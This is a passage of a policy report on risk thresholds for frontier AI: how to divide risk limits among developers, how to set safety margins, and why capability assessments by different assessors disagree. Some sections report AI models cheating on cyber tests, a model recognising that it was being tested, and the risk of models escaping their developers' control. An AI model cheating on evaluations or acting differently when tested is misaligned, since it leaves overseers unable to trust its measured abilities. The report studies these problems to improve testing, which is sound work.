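The public faces the total risk, so a limit on the whole industry makes the most sense in principle. But equal shares would be awkward to run, because if a sixth developer entered the market, each share would fall from 0.00002 to about 0.000017, and a company could break the rule without changing its model. Dividing the limit would also make compliance even harder to test. With five developers and ten attempts a year, each developer could raise the chance of success only from 0.0001 to 0.000102, and a direct trial would need about 400 million people in each group.

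Developers might instead use each other's spare allowance. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuously monitoring an AI system's risk, sets a risk budget for the system's data, hardware and models. It points out that the total can stay within budget even if one part exceeds its share, because another part may use less than its own. Similarly, four developers could add 0.00001 each and a fifth could add 0.00006, for a total of 0.0001. A regulator would need reliable estimates for all five to know whether this was happening.

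For misuse, adding up the risk from each developer's models may be the wrong method. The attackers in the example make ten attempts a year however many models exist, and would probably use whichever model helped most. If all five developers' models raised the chance of success to 0.00013, the industry would still add 0.0003 events a year, not five times as many. The same cap for every model would then be enough. If no model were allowed to raise an attacker's chance of success above 0.00011, measured against a world without AI, the total would stay within the limit however many developers there were.

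This reasoning fails if attackers combine models, for instance by asking one for what another refuses, or if a wider choice of models attracts more attackers. It also fails for loss of control, because each model could escape its developer's control separately. Those risks add up, so developers would need to divide the limit among themselves.

Either rule has to cover small developers too, because if the limit covered only the five largest companies, attackers could use a sixth company's model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics can miss important companies, and gives DeepSeek as an example of a small organisation with an influential model.

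### Safety margins and early warnings

Since risk estimates come as ranges, a standard must specify which point in the range assessors compare with the limit. Suppose two developers each have a central estimate that their model adds 0.00005 events a year, half the limit. The first has good evidence and puts the 95th percentile at 0.00008, so it estimates only a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. The second has weaker evidence and puts the 95th percentile at 0.0005. Both models pass if the standard uses the central estimate, but only the first passes if it uses the 95th percentile.

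A rule based on an upper bound gives companies a reason to collect better evidence, whereas one based on the central estimate lets them ignore their uncertainty. A rule could also use the average, which can differ greatly from the median. In the ransomware scenario, a few very high values pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of their range. A company free to choose between the two could report the median and look much safer.

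But if the uncertainty is large enough, using an upper bound would block almost every model. With ranges as wide as Righetti's, a model could add very little risk and still fail a limit of 0.0001. Koessler and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between holding back a safe model and releasing a dangerous one. A high percentile seems right for an epidemic, which nobody can undo, while a central estimate may be good enough for financial losses that insurance could cover.

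*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends improving estimates over time in stages, from identifying only the worst case to drawing a family of curves that show how likely each level of harm is and how uncertain the estimate is. The paper also recommends Bayesian methods, which start from expert opinion and adjust it as test results arrive. Evidence can reduce disagreement. For example, after forecasters saw the results of the Active Site trial and each other's predictions, their estimates covered a much narrower range.

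The assessor then has to turn the margin into a test score. Suppose that, in a risk model, the central estimate of risk reaches the limit when an AI system scores 60% on a troubleshooting test, and the 95th percentile reaches it at 50%. A standard based on the upper bound would set the capability threshold at 50%. The threshold might need to be lower still to allow for errors in the test itself.

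The faster models improve, the further below that threshold the early-warning level should be. If scores rise by four points a month and a company tests every three months, a model could gain 12 points between tests. For a threshold of 50%, the warning level would then have to be 38% or lower. If it were 45%, a model could score 44% on one test and 56% on the next, crossing the threshold without triggering a warning first. Basing the warning level on expert forecasts would be risky, since most of the experts surveyed were wrong by years about the virology test.

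The same limit determines how effective safeguards must be, as in Campos and colleagues' proposed framework. In the invented example, a model that adds 0.0003 events a year needs safeguards that remove two-thirds of the added risk. If the upper estimate is 0.001, they must remove 90%.

It is uncertain whether real safeguards could achieve this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk rose from 0.3% to 1.25%, then fell to 0.4% with measures against misuse of the models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. These measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk, but the remaining 0.1 percentage points are still ten times a limit of 0.0001 (0.01%). AI developers also cannot introduce the DNA screening themselves.

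### The objection of false precision

Many people doubt that such numbers mean anything. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters need similar past events to base a probability on, and that there are none for human extinction caused by AI. Even seemingly unique events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, have closer parallels than AI-caused extinction does. This argument is strongest for loss of control and weakest for ransomware attacks, which happen constantly and so provide many past cases.

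A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that multiplying many small estimates might be less informative than asking experts how much damage they expect. The commenter also objected that the calculation treats behaviour as fixed, although a profitable attack would attract more criminals and heavy losses would lead companies to improve their defences. Krys, who worked on the nine cyber risk models, agreed that this was probably the models' biggest drawback for now, but was not confident that a single overall estimate would do better.

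A company could also exploit the uncertainty to get the risk estimate it wants. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, which would make it harder for any one of them to influence the overall estimate.

The main reply is that thresholds expressed in words depend on the same assumptions but leave them unstated. Campos and colleagues point out that developers already set a risk tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is. Two companies might disagree about whether a model's help is "significant" because one assumes ten attempts a year and the other assumes 1,000, but this is hard to see unless they state those numbers.

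Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. The terrorism requirement shows that insurers can price events that have not happened, but not that their prices are accurate.

Assessors can also report how much they do not know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends replacing a single probability with two figures, called belief and plausibility. Belief counts only the evidence for an outcome, while plausibility also counts what is unknown. Suppose one side of a die shows a star, two sides do not, and nobody has seen the other three. The belief that a roll will show a star is one in six, and the plausibility is four in six. A regulator could require the plausibility of a catastrophe to stay below the limit, so that a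 company could not pass by failing to investigate.

The reply is a better argument for writing the numbers down than for letting them decide whether a model is released. When experts differ by a factor of ten, a regulator can conclude almost nothing from a result of 0.00009 against a limit of 0.0001. A result 50 times the limit is much harder to dismiss. Estimates also help identify which assumption matters most.

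A standard could remove some of the disagreement by supplying the inputs that depend little on the particular AI model. In the ransomware study, experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Besides a common baseline, a public authority could publish one range for the number of attackers and one for their attempts each year, and revise them as new evidence arrived. Developers would then need to estimate only how much their own models changed these figures. The published ranges might be wrong, but every developer would use the same ones, and critics would have only one set to challenge.

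## Whether two assessors would reach the same verdict

Even if a public authority supplied the number of attackers, someone would still have to measure what each model can do. Two competent assessors can test the same model against the same threshold and reach different verdicts, partly by chance and partly because they made different choices about tasks, tools, effort and scoring.

### One success in ten attempts

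Anthropic's 2024 test of autonomy used an unusually explicit threshold. The company gave Claude 3 Opus five tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help, such as writing a program that copies itself to unprotected machines. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card*, a model reached the warning level for ASL-3 if it passed at least half of the tasks. It passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of attempts.

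Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is exactly 10%, and an assessor makes ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. If two assessors each make ten attempts, either one could be the only one to see a success, so the chance that they disagree is:

2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.45.

They would reach opposite verdicts on the task 45% of the time, even with the same model, task and rule.

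If each assessor made 30 attempts and still required only one success, they would disagree only 8% of the time. But the test would be much easier to pass. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass 45% of the time, up from 18% with ten attempts. To keep the standard the same, the assessors would have to require the same proportion of successes, such as ten in 100.

| True success rate | Passes with 1 success in 10 | Assessors disagree | Passes with 10 successes in 100 | Assessors disagree |
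|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 30% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 48% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 65% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 19% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

With 100 attempts, the assessors almost always agree about a model at 2% or 20%. They still disagree half the time about a model at exactly 10%, and more attempts would not change that. More attempts would, however, narrow the range around the threshold in which assessors are likely to disagree.

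Combining several tasks doesn't solve the problem. Under Anthropic's rule, a model had to pass at least three of the five tasks to reach the warning level. If its true success rate were 5% on each task and the results were independent, it would still reach the warning level about 32% of the time with ten attempts per task.

Anthropic sometimes made fewer than ten attempts if the model was making no progress. It also used easier versions of some tasks, since a model that failed those would fail the full versions too. Easier versions save effort in ruling out an ability, but passing one does not show that the model has it. Claude 3 Opus passed a simplified version of one task, which did not require it to register a web address. Unless the rule said which version counted, one assessor could record that as a pass and another could ignore it.

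### The same model at three institutes

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their scores on two of them. One tests reading and is scored with F1, which combines how much of the correct answer a model gives with how much of its answer is correct.

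| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in steps. The initial gap in their scores came from different limits on answer length and from the software that extracted the final answer. The teams found this by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points, although the model had not changed.

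The reading scores differed because the US team put more work into its prompts. It had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other teams used basic ones. The US score was 9.4 points above the UK's, more than 20 times either team's margin of error. Those margins accounted for chance but not for the choice of prompt. The model would have crossed a threshold of 80 only in the US test.

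The US result is probably the better guide to a dangerous ability, because an attacker can refine prompts too. Assessors therefore have to be at least as good as a capable attacker at capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design, and Anthropic suspected that it had not drawn out the newer model's full ability.

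Differences of five or ten points matter much less when a model is far from the threshold. In July 2026 the UK and US institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Better prompts would probably not have closed a 44-point gap.

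### Scoring and model versions

Assessors must also agree on what counts as success, which is harder for AI agents that take many actions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise in which institutes from nine members of the same network worked on this. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, a pass meant the agent behaved safely. An agent failed if it completed even part of a harmful task. It also failed if it refused a harmless task because a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, although another assessor might reasonably call that refusal safe.

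Technical faults also affected some tasks. Human graders could mark a result as impossible to assess, but the AI graders could not. Seah and colleagues calculated the pass rate as a share of all tasks, including those with faults. If an agent passed 50 of 100 tasks and 20 others failed for technical reasons, its pass rate would be 50% by this method, but 62.5% if the assessor left out the faulty tasks.

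The type of task may matter even more. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that the highest pass rates in tests of agents were 60–70%, for a few combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversation. The models and topics also differed, so the switch to agents may explain only part of the drop.

Models can also reach the right answer by cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the Institute tested five models for cheating on cyber tasks and caught all five. A program that checks only the final answer could count a cheat as a success, while a person who reads the transcript might not. Neither verdict is always right, because finding an unintended way into a system is itself a hacking skill.

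Anthropic's 2024 cyber criterion relied partly on people's judgement, because a model had to convince security researchers that it had an expert's intuition as well as pass a set number of tests. Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one task, but the advisers were not concerned because it had needed substantial hints. Other advisers might have been more worried, since the model often came close to a working attack with detailed hints.

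Two assessors may also be testing different versions of a model. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and warned that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. An assessor with only the public version might see mostly refusals and conclude that the model was much less capable. To check a model against a capability threshold, assessors need the version without safeguards, but to assess residual risk they need the version that customers will use.

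### What the trial with 153 novices found

Trials with people avoid some of the problems of automated tests, but their results can be just as hard to interpret. The largest so far is Active Site's laboratory trial, whose low completion rates surprised forecasters (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

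The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people with language models and five without them completed all three. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

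Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The language-model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

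One assessor could cite the main measure and report no significant uplift, while another could cite the results for regular attenders and report some. Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most convenient result afterwards. A standard for such trials would need to require every developer to do this.

The null result is weak evidence even about the models of mid-2025. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is still some evidence against very large effects.

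The trial provides much less evidence about later models. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes with DNA sequences that held participants back in 2025, and users may get better at questioning them. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of them never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success would not have shown that a novice could carry out the whole process.

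Researchers can still reuse the design in later trials, and the internet-only group provides a rough estimate of how often novices succeed without AI. The trial also supports adding laboratory tests of people to written tests of models, since the same models had done well on written biology tests.

### Results that go out of date

The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. The time horizon is a common measure of how much models can change in that time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder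 tasks.

At that rate, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months, threefold in six and tenfold in a year. Laboratory skills may improve at a different rate, but a six-month-old result for one model is a poor guide to its successor's abilities.

Rapid growth also makes tests less precise, because models soon pass most of the available tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a standard had set a threshold at 24 hours, that test could not have shown whether the model had crossed it.

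The human completion times are also uncertain. METR bases them on people who completed the tasks, and on estimates where nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour estimate could become about 5 or 28 hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise time horizons by 28–47%.

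By contrast, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. It changed more when METR changed the tasks themselves, with the doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The evidence that models are improving quickly is therefore much firmer than the estimate for any one model, which is what a threshold depends on.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy as those that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company that set its early-warning level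 at a tenth of the threshold could get much less warning if the threshold were 30 minutes than if it were five hours.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic saw an early example of a model recognizing a test in 2024, when it hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus to find it. The model found the sentence and added that somebody might have inserted it "to test if I was paying attention". The remark did no harm, but Anthropic noted that such artificial tasks could become a limitation as models improved.

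If a model behaves more cautiously or tries less hard when it recognises a test, the result will understate what it might do in real use. Two assessors might disagree because one built a more realistic test. Even if they agreed, both could be wrong, because the model might have recognised both tests.

There is no complete solution yet, but assessors can make tests more realistic, check transcripts for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and compare the results with how the model behaves after release. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended investing in research on models' internal workings and in tests for deception, so that assessors would not have to rely on behaviour alone.

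### What a common protocol would have to specify

A protocol would start with reference tasks that every assessor runs in the same way, with the same scoring software and rules for partial success, cheating and technical faults. Each assessor would first run them on a reference model whose weights are public. An assessor whose score was more than, say, two points from the agreed one would have to find out why before testing a new model. This check would have caught the difference in Singapore's mathematics score. Laboratories check their instruments in a similar way, using NIST's water samples. The check could use published tasks even if the tasks used in real assessments were secret.

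The protocol would also need to set a **minimum effort** for elicitation, covering the number of attempts, the tools, the time allowed and the work put into prompts. Anthropic's first policy fixed a share of computation for this, but a fixed amount can become inadequate as techniques improve. The protocol could also require assessors to refine prompts on practice tasks until scores stop rising. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends using consistent prompts across models and distinguishing a model's refusal to do a task from its inability to do it.

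If two assessors still disagreed, the right response would depend on the reason. If one had used better prompts, the higher score should count, because it proves that the model has the ability, which the weaker prompts may have failed to bring out. If the difference could be chance, they should combine their attempts and apply the same required success rate to the total. Always taking the higher result would cause false alarms. In the earlier example, a model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 64% chance of passing at least one of two ten-attempt tests.

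**Reporting uncertainty** would show when a test was too small to be conclusive. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, using a 95% confidence limit. To show that the rate is below 10%, an assessor would need at least 29 failures in a row. The protocol could therefore allow a verdict of "undetermined", as Liu proposed for the US cyber tests, and specify whether the developer must add safeguards while testing continues. For trials with people, it should require researchers to state the smallest effect they could reliably detect.

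Each result also needs an expiry date. Even if developers retested every three months, time horizons would grow by about 80% between tests at METR's latest rate, so developers should also retest after a major update or when a new tool makes the model noticeably more capable. Developers cannot repeat an eight-week laboratory trial that often, but they could use quick tests to decide when a new trial is necessary, if they check the quick tests against earlier trials.

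Finally, **assessors' access** must be broad enough for a second team to check the first. Both teams need the same version of the model, with safeguards off where necessary, and the full transcripts and scoring code. Even when assessors have this access, outsiders may not be able to check their verdict. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion. A company may have good commercial reasons for such redactions, but a protocol could still require it to show a second assessor the full evidence under the same confidentiality rules.
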